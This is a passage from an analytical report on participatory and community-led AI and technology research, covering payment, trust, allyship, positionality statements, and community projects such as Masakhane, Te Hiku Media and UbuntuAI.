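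Partners may also want some control over the system. One researcher Majumdar interviewed built an elaborate interface because the partner organisation wanted to be able to adjust the system. Once its staff trusted the results, they hardly needed the interface, but the researcher believed they would never have used the system without it. The groups in Lee's experiment also valued a control that most of them never used.

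Crediting participants is harder, because research ethics usually requires hiding their names. Members of the online communities wanted recognition for their ideas, so Zent and colleagues offered to name them in the paper. They made the offer after paying people, so that nobody's fee depended on the answer, and explained that the choice would be permanent.

Formal agreements take time. A data use agreement, which sets out what researchers may do with a partner's records, has to pass through university lawyers, and small nonprofits may not know they need one. One researcher spent most of a year persuading a partner to share its data, and finally sent a student to work there as an intern. In another project, the partner discovered after several months that it had never collected the data.

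A community may still object to research that a university has approved. Ethics boards at American universities review research on people, but their rules protect individual subjects and largely ignore harm to groups. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system, banned the University of Minnesota from contributing code after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed changes as an experiment. Zent and colleagues, who work at the same university, describe this as a clash between the university's idea of research on human subjects and the community's. All four communities in their workshops opposed studies that deceive people, although ethics boards commonly allow deception when they think the risk to individuals is small.

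### Payment and fatigue

Community organisations often run on small budgets and volunteer work. One of Majumdar's interviewees said that a research project "isn't part of their job description" for partners' staff, and that nobody pays them extra for it. One of the paper's authors relied on unpaid volunteers in a time zone twelve hours away, and several projects became unsustainable. One of Kim's interviewees said that researchers should pay the participants, the staff and the organisation itself, since somebody has to arrange the meetings. Community partners quoted in the William T. Grant Foundation's *Toward Equitable Collaboration* complained that universities were better prepared to work with industry than to support community-led research.

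Researchers owe participants payment for their work, so payment is a poor substitute for trust. The radiation oncologists did not care about money, and offering it can make a stranger's email more suspicious. Payment also suits some communities better than others. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, and organisers in the online workshops suggested that researchers could donate to a cause the community chose. InTheRooms charges researchers to advertise their studies to its members.

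Paying a community does not give it more time, however. Lane Rasberry, a Wikipedia editor and organiser, told the workshop that researchers want more of the community's time than it has to give, and proposed allocating that time centrally and fairly. Even small requests add up to damage that Zent and colleagues call "paper-cut harms". Researchers often go back to the same administrators or members of minorities, who feel exploited and may leave. Some of the effort is also wasted, as when one research team planned to survey 100,000 Wikipedia members and realised only halfway through that it could not reach nearly so many.

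Wikipedia once had a committee to screen research proposals, but it could not keep up with their number and variety. The community now publishes guidelines and an index where researchers can register a project, with its funding, timetable and planned number of participants. Anyone planning a study can use the index to see what others have already asked. Many researchers never use it, and some editors think too few people know it exists.

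### Reporting back

Residents at both sets of workshops in Chicago complained that researchers never returned with their results. At the senior centre, the team wrote a one-page summary of what people had said, with a list of local health resources. The project on city technology produced a flyer, a white paper and a presentation. One participant, a Latino man who doubted that earlier research had helped his neighbourhood, asked the team to email him its academic papers as well.

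When Zent and colleagues asked how researchers could repay a community, most people wanted to hear about findings they could use. An article behind a paywall does not help them, and one written for other academics helps little more. Participants also wanted to hear about studies that found nothing, so that the next team would not repeat them.

Bad news is harder to handle. People at the InTheRooms workshops considered what would happen if a study found that the site did not help members stay sober in the long run. They feared that publishing it would drive away people who had nowhere else to go, and wanted researchers to stay positive and offer solutions. That is a reasonable request about how to present a finding. But people choosing how to get sober also need to know what works, so researchers cannot let the community decide whether to publish it.

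Zent and colleagues suggest that researchers share their results with a community and wait for an agreed time before publishing, as computer security researchers do when they report a flaw to a company. The community could use that time to prepare a reply or change how it works. Agreeing on the waiting period before anyone knows the results would be much easier than negotiating it afterwards. Zent and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

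### An exit that leaves something behind

Software built with grant money often falls out of use when the grant ends. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that algorithms they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use after the hand-over. The researchers had moved to other universities, or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data and the algorithm no longer fitted. Majumdar and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of AI projects for social impact never leave the research and development stage.

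Money for maintenance is hard to find and does not always help. One research group gave wildlife organisations grants to hire people to look after its system, but the organisations still couldn't keep it going. The researcher who built the algorithm for the HIV prevention work said the drop-in centres would probably have liked that work to continue, but they could not afford to provide it themselves. An organisation that relies on volunteers also has to train new people every time somebody leaves.

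Partners may keep benefits other than the technology itself. One nonprofit never adopted the algorithm for its daily work but benefited from the project's administrative help. Others gained better data collection habits, funding, or more credibility with government. In Chicago, the lead researcher on the city technology project used its findings to argue for an annual grant for small nonprofits led by community members, and joined the board that awards it. The grant pays for residents' own civic technology solutions to local problems and doesn't depend on any program the researchers wrote.

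Long relationships also make the end of any single project matter less. Kim's interviewees described senior academics who stay in touch with the same organisations for years while students come and go, each taking on a piece of work small enough to finish. Community groups had made clear to one of them that they would not accept researchers who arrive, produce a paper and leave.

### What organisations say about technology companies

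Most of these accounts come from universities, and most give the researchers' side. For *Towards Equitable Community-Industry Collaborations*, Erete, Corbett and colleagues (2025) held design workshops with 18 people who worked at community nonprofits that had collaborated with technology firms. Four things shaped the participants' experience: differences in culture and organisational norms, what the researchers call "setting the table", the relationships within the project, and how the collaboration felt. Erete and colleagues trace much of this to differences in power between the two sides, and recommend that partners reflect on those differences to work together more fairly.

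The sample is small and doesn't include organisations that turned companies down. Google also lists the paper among its own research publications, so its view is not entirely independent of the industry. Still, companies plausibly pose a particular problem, because their priorities can change faster than a community can adapt. One of Majumdar's interviewees had an industry partner that turned to generative AI soon after the launch of ChatGPT and neglected their joint project. A nonprofit that had spent a year persuading its members to take part in such a project would have to explain to them why it had stopped, and they might blame the nonprofit as much as the company.

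### Can a survey measure trust?

To measure whether their workshops had changed anything, Zent and colleagues asked participants before and after which type of trust mainly described the relationship between their community and the research team. The six options came from earlier work on community-based participatory research and ranged from suspicion to trust that can withstand disagreement.

| Type of trust | What it means | Before | After |
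|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | The partners do not trust each other | 2% | 2% |
| Neutral | They are still getting to know each other | 22% | 8% |
| Role-based | Trust rests on someone's title, with little or no direct contact | 15% | 5% |
| Functional | They work together for a set purpose and time, and some mistrust may remain | 23% | 23% |
| Proxy | People trust a partner because someone they trust invited them | 12% | 8% |
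| Reflective | Trust allows for mistakes, and the partners can talk through their differences | 26% | 54% |

The share who chose reflective trust rose by 28 percentage points, and the neutral, role-based and proxy answers fell by the same amount combined. This fits the idea that an invitation from a trusted person gives outsiders initial access, and that people judge the outsiders for themselves once they have met them. The share who chose functional trust did not change, so almost a quarter of the answers still described a working arrangement in which mistrust might remain.

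The types also don't form as clear a scale as their order suggests. Someone can trust a research team because a friend invited them and also see the project as a short-term arrangement, but respondents were asked for one main type. People may also choose the highest type for a team that is friendly and honest but lets them decide very little.

Participants answered the second survey soon after the two-hour workshops, for the team that had just hosted them and was about to pay them $40, so politeness could account for some of the change. Without a comparison group or a later survey, the figures are not enough to tell whether the workshops caused the change or whether it lasted. The 64 participants also do not represent communities as large as Wikipedia, which has 48 million registered editors.

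The choice of communities probably mattered most. All four had experience of research and were willing to collaborate, and the team recruited through organisers it already knew. Only 2% of the answers described suspicion even before the workshops began. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that people with the most negative views of research may have stayed away. They had also planned to include the Linux community, but their contact there advised against it because of the harm the researchers' university had done.

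## What does being an ally involve?

Allyship is sustained work by outsiders in support of a marginalised group, on that group's terms and with some personal sacrifice. It demands more than earning a community's trust, which an outsider can do by being honest and keeping promises, without giving up much. For example, a developer at the clinic might feel sorry for patients who cannot text, which is sympathy, or sign a pledge on accessible design, which is a stated position. To act as an ally, the developer might find out that these patients want to keep a staffed phone line, and then argue for it with the managers, even when this annoys them and delays the chatbot.

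Much of the writing on allyship in technology comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. *Transforming Queer Health Technologies Through Community-Based Systems Design* (Liang, 2023) reprints a 2021 study in which Calvin Liang, Sean Munson and Julie Kientz asked 24 researchers in the field about their work with marginalised people, defined as anyone oppressed by a system of power. Ten answered a survey, five gave interviews and nine did both. Most worked in the United States. Of the 19 who answered a question about themselves, 14 said they had at least one marginalised identity.

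The team set out to study allyship and was surprised to find that it was only one of several problems, which they describe as four "tensions": exploitation, membership, disclosure and allyship. They doubt that anyone can fully resolve these, because precautions against one harm can cause another, but they still want researchers to carry on.

Liang and colleagues interviewed researchers about what they thought of their own conduct, but did not interview the people those researchers had studied. The paper also gives advice based on the interviews, earlier scholarship and activists' guides, but does not test whether following it helps anyone.

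### Exploitation

Many of the researchers felt guilty about how little they gave back. One said that participants' knowledge and time had gone into papers, awards and fellowships for the researcher. The researchers tried to make the exchange fairer by paying people, staying in touch and asking participants to check their interpretations. Liang and colleagues point out that participants may not feel as exploited as researchers fear, and suggest asking them.

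Researchers can also exploit one another. A disabled or transgender researcher invited to join a project may not know whether the team wants their expertise or just wants to look inclusive. Refusing is uncomfortable too. Cynthia Bennett, a disabled accessibility researcher, often felt that "if I don't do this, somebody is going to mess it up". Another interviewee liked to check his plans with colleagues from the group he was studying, but there were so few that he worried about overloading them, and he could not think of any Black trans women in the field.

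Even with good intentions, asking for help burdens a few people, while not asking risks mistakes that harm many. One interviewee suggested questions to consider before asking, such as why you are asking this particular person, whether you could look the answer up, and what they will get in return. Liang and colleagues advise researchers to pay participants more when they ask for it and to explain at the start what will happen when the study ends.

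They also think that individuals cannot solve the problem alone, because the field rewards quick and novel work. A theorist quoted in *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation* (2024) admires research based on interviews and similar methods, but says "I don't think it will get me tenure".

### Insiders and outsiders

Membership means sharing an identity or experience with the people you study. Jean Hardy, an LGBT researcher who has lived in rural communities, told Liang and colleagues that this made it quicker to bond with rural LGBTQ people and get past superficial exchanges. Others said membership gave them confidence, and some readers take a paper more seriously when its authors belong to the group.

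That authority has drawbacks. Bennett said that the field accepts disabled researchers more readily when they work on disability than on other topics. She also worried that readers would hesitate to question her work when they should. Hardy warned that having an LGBTQ person on the team does not rule out bad research. Insiders can also hold power over their own communities. Villenas, a Chicana scholar whom Liang and colleagues quote, described herself as both colonised and coloniser, because a white university had trained and authorised her to write about Latino communities.

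Insiders also have a stake in what they find. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) shows this in a company rather than a marginalised community. Its first author was the company's AI governance officer and was responsible for the compliance work being studied. The role gave the officer access that outsiders rarely get, but the officer could not fully separate the interpretation from a professional interest in success. A co-author with no ties to the company held weekly meetings to challenge overstated claims.

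Sometimes the identity an insider shares with a community is too broad to give them the knowledge a project needs. In *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito, 2025), Michael Ann DeVito, a trans woman, recalls joining South Asian colleagues as a graduate student on a project about how Hijra in Bangladesh use technology. Hijra are a South Asian community whom scholars have often described as a third gender. For context, DeVito relied on the standard book, by a cisgender (not transgender) woman from New York. South Asian trans women later told her that many people labelled Hijra see themselves as trans women and reject the third-gender label. The team had a trans woman and South Asians, but it needed someone who was both, and preferably a Hijra.

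Researchers disagree about whether outsiders should lead such research. One qualitative researcher interviewed for *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) avoids studying communities they are not embedded in. But if everyone did this, a field with few researchers from marginalised groups would mostly ignore those groups and leave those few researchers to do all the work. An interviewee in Liang's study preferred to do the work and try to improve at it. Hardy was torn, and admitted doubting the expertise of outsiders who present such work at conferences.

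Liang and colleagues advise judging researchers by the care they took rather than using identity to decide who may do research. That is a good answer to whether outsiders may take part, but leading a project also means choosing the question and having the final say on the findings. More care would have helped the Hijra project only if the team had asked Hijra how to describe them and accepted the answer. An outsider can reasonably manage the grant and run the interviews if insiders can overrule them on such points. A mixed team makes this easier. *AI for Abolition?* (2025), for example, has a first author from outside the communities that prisons affect most and a co-author personally affected by the criminal justice system.

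### Positionality statements

Many researchers now include a positionality statement, which describes their backgrounds and how these may have shaped the work. In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study conducted with professional caregivers on a proposed AI care system, the team discloses that the lead facilitator is a Black woman from a low-income background with relatives in care work. The team also warns that none of its members were Tongan, unlike some participants, and that this may have affected the sessions and the interpretation. Readers can therefore treat the team's account of those participants with more caution.

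Most positionality statements seem less useful. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024) cites a review of 88 papers on privacy and marginalised groups. Only 23% had a statement, and these were often short descriptions of the authors' identities. Most papers did not discuss how those identities might have affected the research.

Statements can also put their writers at risk by revealing their identities, a problem called the tension of disclosure. One of Liang's interviewees "didn't want to out myself in print forever", but would have done so as a junior researcher if reviewers had insisted. Another tells participants about his identity but leaves it out of papers, because a future government might attack people like him. A white author who mentions being white takes a much smaller risk. If authors leave the statement out, reviewers may make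 wrong assumptions that the authors can correct only by outing themselves.

For this reason, Liang and colleagues oppose making statements a norm. They suggest that authors consider disclosing only to reviewers, and that reviewers check whether an account of the study's ethical precautions would answer their question. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024), a review of research involving neurodivergent people, such as autistic people, includes a statement but says that nobody should have to disclose. Glessmer (2024) reports a similar argument by Oswald, that journals and reviewers who demand disclosure overlook their own power.

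Some critics want to abolish positionality statements. Savolainen and colleagues (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, argue that authors cannot write credible ones because the biases they are trying to report also shape the report. They add that reducing bias in the scientific literature does not depend on the life stories of individual scholars. In an opinion piece for UnHerd, Savolainen says that the statements mainly signal loyalty to "social justice" ideology. But Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* recommends them even for quantitative work, where a claim to neutrality can hide the researcher's influence.

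The first objection is right about unconscious bias, but readers can learn that nobody on the caregiver team was Tongan without trusting the team's self-knowledge. The second objection is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Anyone with the recordings can recalculate a speech recogniser's error rate, whoever measured it first, but readers of an interview study depend much more on the team's interpretation.

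Gani and Khan (2024) make a different criticism in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, arguing that publicly confessing privilege can reinforce the hierarchies it is supposed to expose. A privileged author also gives up very little by confessing, so the confession is poor evidence of allyship.

### Who decides how a group is described?

Ajmani and colleagues want researchers to do more than disclose. They propose that research should protect epistemic autonomy, which they define as a person's ability to govern how they know themselves and how the world knows them. This means people should be able to speak about their experience without others dismissing or attacking them out of prejudice, and to choose the terms that describe it. Leah Ajmani, a cisgender woman, wrote the paper with DeVito and Talia Bhatt, who are both trans women. Their evidence is six stories from Bhatt's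 and DeVito's lives.

Bhatt describes having authority that other people gave her and could take away. She helped run a Facebook group for queer Asians, but the cisgender moderators accepted her judgement only on members who were also gender minorities. When she objected to a discussion in which members ruled out dating trans people, they dismissed her objection. In a mostly white Slack group, people of colour were supposed to moderate people of colour, but their decisions counted only when they agreed with the majority.

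DeVito later tried to prevent this in a study of dating apps for lesbians, which involved both cisgender and transgender women. Her study design included rules giving priority to the needs of trans women, especially Black trans women, both in discussions and in decisions about design and policy. She expected cisgender participants to object, but none did. The researchers also followed the rules when writing up the study, even where they might have chosen differently. The clinic could adopt a similar rule, giving priority to patients who cannot text when patients' interests conflict.

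These are the researchers' own accounts, and DeVito had no comparison group to show what the rules changed. Ajmani and colleagues also make the very strong claim that a person's experience is their reality and that researchers should not judge whether it is real. People are usually the best authorities on what happened to them and what to call themselves, but they can be wrong about causes. A patient knows that the chatbot turned her away, but may not know whether a software error or a clinic policy caused this. The principle also gives little guidance when members of a group disagree about a term.

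### Sharing power with street outreach workers

*A Method to the Madness* (Erete, Rankin and Thomas, 2023) describes a project in which outsiders gave up some of their control. Sheena Erete, who also worked on the Chicago workshops, spent two years designing a mobile app with street outreach workers in the city. The workers are residents who were once involved in gangs and now mediate conflicts in their neighbourhoods before they turn violent. An administrator at their organisation proposed the project. Erete is Black but does not come from those neighbourhoods, so she spent about six months visiting and listening before planning any research.

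Erete and colleagues use the project to demonstrate a five-step analysis of power. They wrote the analysis after the project, although the question of who held power had shaped many of the original decisions. The table applies the analysis to research funding.

| Step | What it shows about funding |
|---|---|
| Find where harm is concentrated | Rules on who can get money and what counts as success |
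| Identify who holds power, and through which systems | Funders and universities, in a system where racism and class affect who can apply |
| Describe the assumptions that hold this together | Measurable results matter most, and community groups provide services but do not produce knowledge |
| Examine how weaker groups are controlled, watched or pushed to conform | Short grants, frequent reports and demands out of proportion to the money |
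| Look for acts of resistance | The university led some grants and the outreach organisation led others |

The partners decided not to involve the police. The outreach workers refused to let researchers follow them at work because it would damage their reputation on the street. Reviewers later criticised the study for lacking observations of their work. Erete gave up the university's intellectual property in the app so that the organisation could use it to raise money. Others advised her against it, and as a junior academic she had to convince the dean and the provost, who had power over her career.

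Erete thinks she made a mistake with the data, because the academics analysed it themselves and asked the outreach workers only to comment on the main themes. She now budgets for paying community members to take part in the analysis.

The project is a good example of sharing control, but it cannot show whether sharing control made the app better. Forty-eight workers used the app, and the team interviewed 18 before and after. Some funders wanted to see fewer homicides, which Erete considered an unrealistic test because so many things affect violence. Parts of the analysis also go beyond the evidence. Erete and colleagues treat urgency and a preference for written documents as characteristics of white supremacy, but both are common in small charities with grant deadlines. Doubts about that explanation do not undermine the account of who controlled the money.

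### Can people call themselves allies?

Several of Liang's interviewees distrusted the word "ally". Hardy said it had become "a word that anybody can attach themselves to". Another said people who adopt the label often fail to defend the community when a conflict arises. Bennett disliked ally training and badges because they suggest allyship is something you can complete. One interviewee objected to the idea itself, saying it focuses on people the problem does not affect and makes them feel included when they already are.

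Activists and writers have made similar criticisms. The writer Roxane Gay, whom Liang and colleagues quote, says that "Black people do not need allies". She wants others to treat the problems of oppression as their own, even if they cannot fully understand them, and to stop seeking absolution. The group Indigenous Action prefers the term "accomplices", for people who do their research before approaching a community, accept being held accountable and do not turn the role into a new identity.

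Gay and Indigenous Action ask outsiders to do more, so their criticism is no reason to stay away. Liang and colleagues respond by keeping allyship as a way of working but rejecting "ally" as an identity. Rejecting the label doesn't stop people from acting as allies for selfish reasons. The rights to the app are worth the same to the outreach organisation whether Erete gave them up out of conviction or for praise. Motives matter more over time, because someone who helps for praise may stop helping when the praise stops.

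The group itself could decide who counts as an ally. This would prevent people from simply claiming the title, but somebody would have to speak for the group. People who depend on a project may also be afraid to criticise it, as some tenants of the Chicago senior centre were afraid to complain to its management, so their praise is weak evidence that someone is an ally. The outreach workers' case is stronger evidence, because they could refuse to let researchers follow them and the project went ahead on their terms.

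## What happens when a community builds its own AI?

The outreach workers' organisation in Chicago could use its app to raise money because a university researcher gave up the rights to it. Other communities have started projects themselves and owned them from the beginning. They choose what to build and don't have to persuade an outside developer to listen, but they have to find data, computers and money, and much of that still comes from outsiders.

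Two of the best-documented examples are in language technology. Companies tend to build first for languages with plenty of digital text and recordings to train on. Speakers of other languages, which researchers call low-resource languages, may wait a long time for someone else to make tools that work.

### Masakhane and translation for African languages

Africa has 2,144 living languages, and most have little presence online. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that Wikipedia had about six million articles in English in May 2020. It had 59,000 in Swahili, which has 98 million speakers, and none in Luo, which has 4.2 million. African researchers were also scarce at the five major language technology conferences in 2018, where five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations were African.

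Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference. *Masakhane* (2020) describes it as an open-source research effort that works online across the continent. Anyone could join, with or without training, and within about a year it had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Most of the 37 who answered an early survey were undergraduates, not necessarily in computer science.

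Nekoto and colleagues divide the work of building a translation system among people who write texts, translators, curators who choose which texts to use, technologists who train the model and evaluators who judge its output. Projects on low-resource languages often lack speakers of those languages. In an earlier project on Nepali, Sinhala, Khmer and Pashto, neither the curators nor the evaluators understood the languages.

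Masakhane did not assign jobs to its members. Someone might join to translate school materials, then learn to train a model from the network's tutorials, and later advise others on which texts to write. Researchers from abroad taught machine learning, and African members introduced them to the languages and their speakers. Members met by video every week, published notes for those who could not attend, and voted on the agenda.

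Some members created new data. A group of Nigerians translated their own writing into Yoruba and Igbo, including religious stories and undergraduate theses. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped a technologist obtain parliamentary translations that were public in principle but accessible only through internal tools.

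The network's main product was a set of 46 benchmarks, each a trained model with its code and a published score for later researchers to beat. They covered translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three languages into English. Thirty-three members chose the languages they cared about and built the benchmarks.

Most of the models learned from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts written for missionary purposes. Researchers commonly score translation models with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the words and short phrases in a machine's translation match those in a human one. These scores were unreliable here because a model that has learned from religious texts may score well on other religious texts and badly on anything else.

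Eleven members volunteered to check translations in nine languages, often with help from family or friends. In ten days they produced 707 corrected translations from the machine's output for a COVID-19 survey and TED talks. The corrected survey could then be used directly to collect responses. Nekoto and colleagues recalculated BLEU, this time comparing the machine's output with the corrected translations.

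| Language | Training examples | BLEU on religious text | BLEU after correction, COVID-19 survey | BLEU after correction, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | not tested |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | not tested |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | not tested | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
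| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | not tested |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | not tested | 60.5 |

The corrected scores should overstate the quality of the machine's translations, because any phrase the evaluator finds acceptable stays unchanged and counts as a match. Even so, they were lower than the religious-text scores for six of the nine languages. For Dendi, the evaluator made more edits than the corrected text had words.

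Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data and similar automatic scores, but on the survey Igbo scored 11.9 and Yoruba 85.9. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects, which were mixed in the training texts, while the evaluator had to choose one. Evaluators also had to work out how to type Igbo's accents without a suitable keyboard, and whether to borrow a foreign word for terms like "data".

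There were only eleven evaluators for nine languages, though, so one person's scoring habits could change a score substantially. Two people checked the Hausa survey and gave nearly the same total, 27.0 and 26.6, but they agreed only modestly about which sentences were worst (a correlation of 0.56). The very high Yoruba score may partly reflect a lenient evaluator.

Nekoto and colleagues call the project an experiment and measure its success by the number and variety of people, languages and results. On that measure it did well, and more than ten members went on to publish papers of their own. But they didn't compare it with an alternative, such as a small paid team of linguists. The human checks do show that speakers were needed to identify several systems that looked usable from their automatic scores but weren't.

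By 2026 the Masakhane network had also become a channel for grants. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the Masakhane African Languages Hub received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, and chose 26 projects that build datasets, models or applications. Grants go up to $250,000, and the partners are the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

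The funded projects Microsoft lists include a Sierra Leonean foundation's collection of Krio speech and text, and a Malawian research institute's Chichewa voice service for health and farming. Some of the money goes to organisations based elsewhere, such as World Food Program USA, whose project covers seven languages. In 2020 the members picked languages by volunteering to work on them, but now people apply and the Hub chooses.

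### Te Hiku Media and te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. According to the public broadcaster RNZ, it is a charity founded in 1990 and collectively owned by five iwi, or Māori tribes. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that by 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so the station set out to teach a computer to do it, with a grant from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science.

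Training a speech recogniser requires recordings paired with the exact words spoken. Te Hiku started by recording elders, because theirs was the speech it wanted to transcribe. But it needed far more recordings, including from children, middle-aged people and learners. In 2018 it ran a ten-day competition in which people read phrases aloud through an app. *Chicken-and-egg problem*, a 2022 account of the campaign, reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, 310 hours in all. That averages about seven and a half minutes per person, though one contributor, the educator Te Mihinga Komen, read 4,000 phrases.

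Money was one motive, but contributors also trusted the organisation with their voices. Komen recalls Te Hiku's promise as "We look after it, but you still own your audio". A company could also have offered a prize, but contributors would have been less likely to believe the same promise from it.

In one of their case studies, Birhane and colleagues note that the community also labelled and cleaned the data. The station's leaders, Mahelona and Jones, say in *Indigenous ASR* (2020) that they used this data to build the first automatic speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and began using it to speed up transcription of the archive.

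The recogniser is 92% accurate in te reo and 82% accurate in speech that mixes te reo with English, according to Telkom University's *Māori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). If those figures measure word accuracy, as is usual, it gets about one word in twelve wrong in te reo and nearly one in five in bilingual speech. The te reo error rate is close to Whisper-large-v3's with white American speakers, although the recordings differ. The lower accuracy in bilingual speech matters because many people switch between the languages in ordinary conversation.

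### Why Te Hiku kept the data

Birhane and colleagues describe how the community had to act to keep companies from getting the recordings, at a time when Western initiatives were pressing for open data. Māori argued that keeping the data preserved their autonomy and right to self-determination. They also held that any project using the data should be carried out by Māori and directly benefit them.

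Te Hiku also had a more practical worry about making the archive public. According to *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer*, which reports a talk by Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, the elders' recordings include detailed knowledge of traditional medicine, such as which side of a tree to take bark from. Te Hiku expected drug companies to want this knowledge, and nobody could take it back once the recordings were public.

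Te Hiku released its model under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the licence allows Te Hiku to use the speech data only for the benefit of the Māori people. An ordinary open licence lets anyone use data for almost anything, usually as long as they give credit.

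This is an example of data sovereignty, a people's right to govern how others collect, store and use data about or from them. It goes further than privacy, which mainly protects individuals. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes Māori data sovereignty as holding anyone who uses Māori data to Māori standards and laws rather than those of the colonial government. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, campaigns for this. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) says that New Zealand then had no law specifically on AI, but that any future regulation would have to respect the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

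Indigenous researchers set out similar ideas in the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The principles respond to an open-science standard that covers how to make data easy to find, access, combine and reuse, but not who gains from it. Te Hiku's campaign came a year earlier and drew on Māori ideas of guardianship, but its practice illustrates all four principles.

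| Principle | What it asks | What Te Hiku does |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data | Its licence permits only uses that benefit Māori |
| Authority to control | They should decide who uses the data and how | Five iwi own the organisation that holds the recordings |
| Responsibility | People who work with the data should support self-determination and show how they do it | Indigenous staff made up nine of the eleven people on its data science project in 2024 |
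| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing should come first, from collection to reuse | It protects elders' knowledge that outsiders could exploit |

The licence has limits. Somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit to Māori, and a researcher with a harmless project has to ask permission. The licence also covers only what Te Hiku holds. A company can still train an AI on te reo from public websites and videos, and the licence gives Te Hiku no say over that.

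Masakhane made the opposite choice in 2020 and published its models, code and data for anyone to use. That suited a network that wanted to attract researchers, and it could hardly have claimed exclusive rights over JW300, which came from a church. *Knowledge Governance and Just AI* points out that the translation tools depended on using that collection under fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. If every owner of text had followed Te Hiku's example, Masakhane's volunteers would have had much less text to train models on.

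Open data also helps people who have contributed nothing. Several of the 2026 grants pay for open collections, which companies that build general-purpose models can use like anyone else. Speakers might get better service from those models, but they could no longer bargain over the data. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) presents the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, made for African datasets, as a response to inequities in the standard open licences.

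### UbuntuAI and the attempt to charge for data

A third project, UbuntuAI, tried to make AI companies pay. In 2023, OpenAI gave it and nine other teams $100,000 each to test ways of involving the public in AI. OpenAI wanted public deliberation on questions such as which requests a chatbot should refuse. The UbuntuAI team, led by Ron Eglash and Audrey Bennett at the University of Michigan, proposed to work on who profits from AI instead, and OpenAI agreed.

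*Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023) starts from a dilemma for African artists. If they let companies train on their work, they lose control of it and earn nothing, but if they refuse, AI systems will have little information about African art. When the team asked an AI website for sample questions about African art, nearly all concerned Europe, such as when African art began to influence Picasso.

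They designed a platform to get around this:

1. Artists upload images of their work and describe how and why they made it. African organisations that know the artists check who they are.
2. An AI company that wants the whole collection pays into a fund.
3. The fund pays the artists by lottery.
4. Visitors can also buy a piece, or license an image, from the artist directly.
5. Eventually the contributors take over the ownership and running of the platform.

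The lottery addresses an old problem with paying people for data. Data is valuable to a company only in bulk, so each person's share is tiny. If 40,000 people split $40,000, each gets a dollar, which is less than it would cost to send. The team set aside $40,000 of OpenAI's grant to start the fund and planned to give $1,000 to one artist a week for 40 weeks. They conceded that a lottery fits poorly with Ubuntu, which values relationships, and planned to let artists pool their tickets.

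The platform was built, and it has 400 contributors from seven African countries, according to the University of Michigan's undated account, *Ubuntu-AI*. The account also reports that artists have tried a prototype of the first AI tool they helped develop. The team reports on the project's own page, *Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023), that it has distributed more than $40,000, which would be about $100 each if split equally among 400 people.

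That money came from the research grant, however. The fund depended on selling the collection to AI companies, and the project's accounts describe no such sale. A company that can copy pictures from the internet for free has little reason to buy a few hundred artists' work, unless a court or a law makes copying expensive. Ownership had not passed to the artists either. Contributors could comment on one another's work, but the forums and voting software were still to come.

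The team has since turned to craft workers in Detroit. It hopes they will make products from designs that African artists license through the platform, partly because the cost of shipping finished goods from Africa uses up the profit. Licensing designs may suit the artists better than selling training data, since a workshop wants a particular design and would pay for it.

Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, found that UbuntuAI was the only one of the ten teams that tried to work out how an affected community could have some ownership of a model's output. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, more cautiously describe it as exploratory work that touches the collaborate mode. That seems right, because the artists helped create the collection but the university team still ran it.

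### Who pays for the computers?

All three projects relied on outside support. Masakhane's members trained their models on Colab, Google's online service for running code, and a grant from Google Cloud covered the larger datasets. OpenAI paid for UbuntuAI. Te Hiku relies on public money for Papa Reo, its main language technology programme. RNZ reports that the government's science fund agreed to support Papa Reo for seven years, from 2020 to 2027, and that Te Hiku was the only non-university applicant to win such funding in that round.

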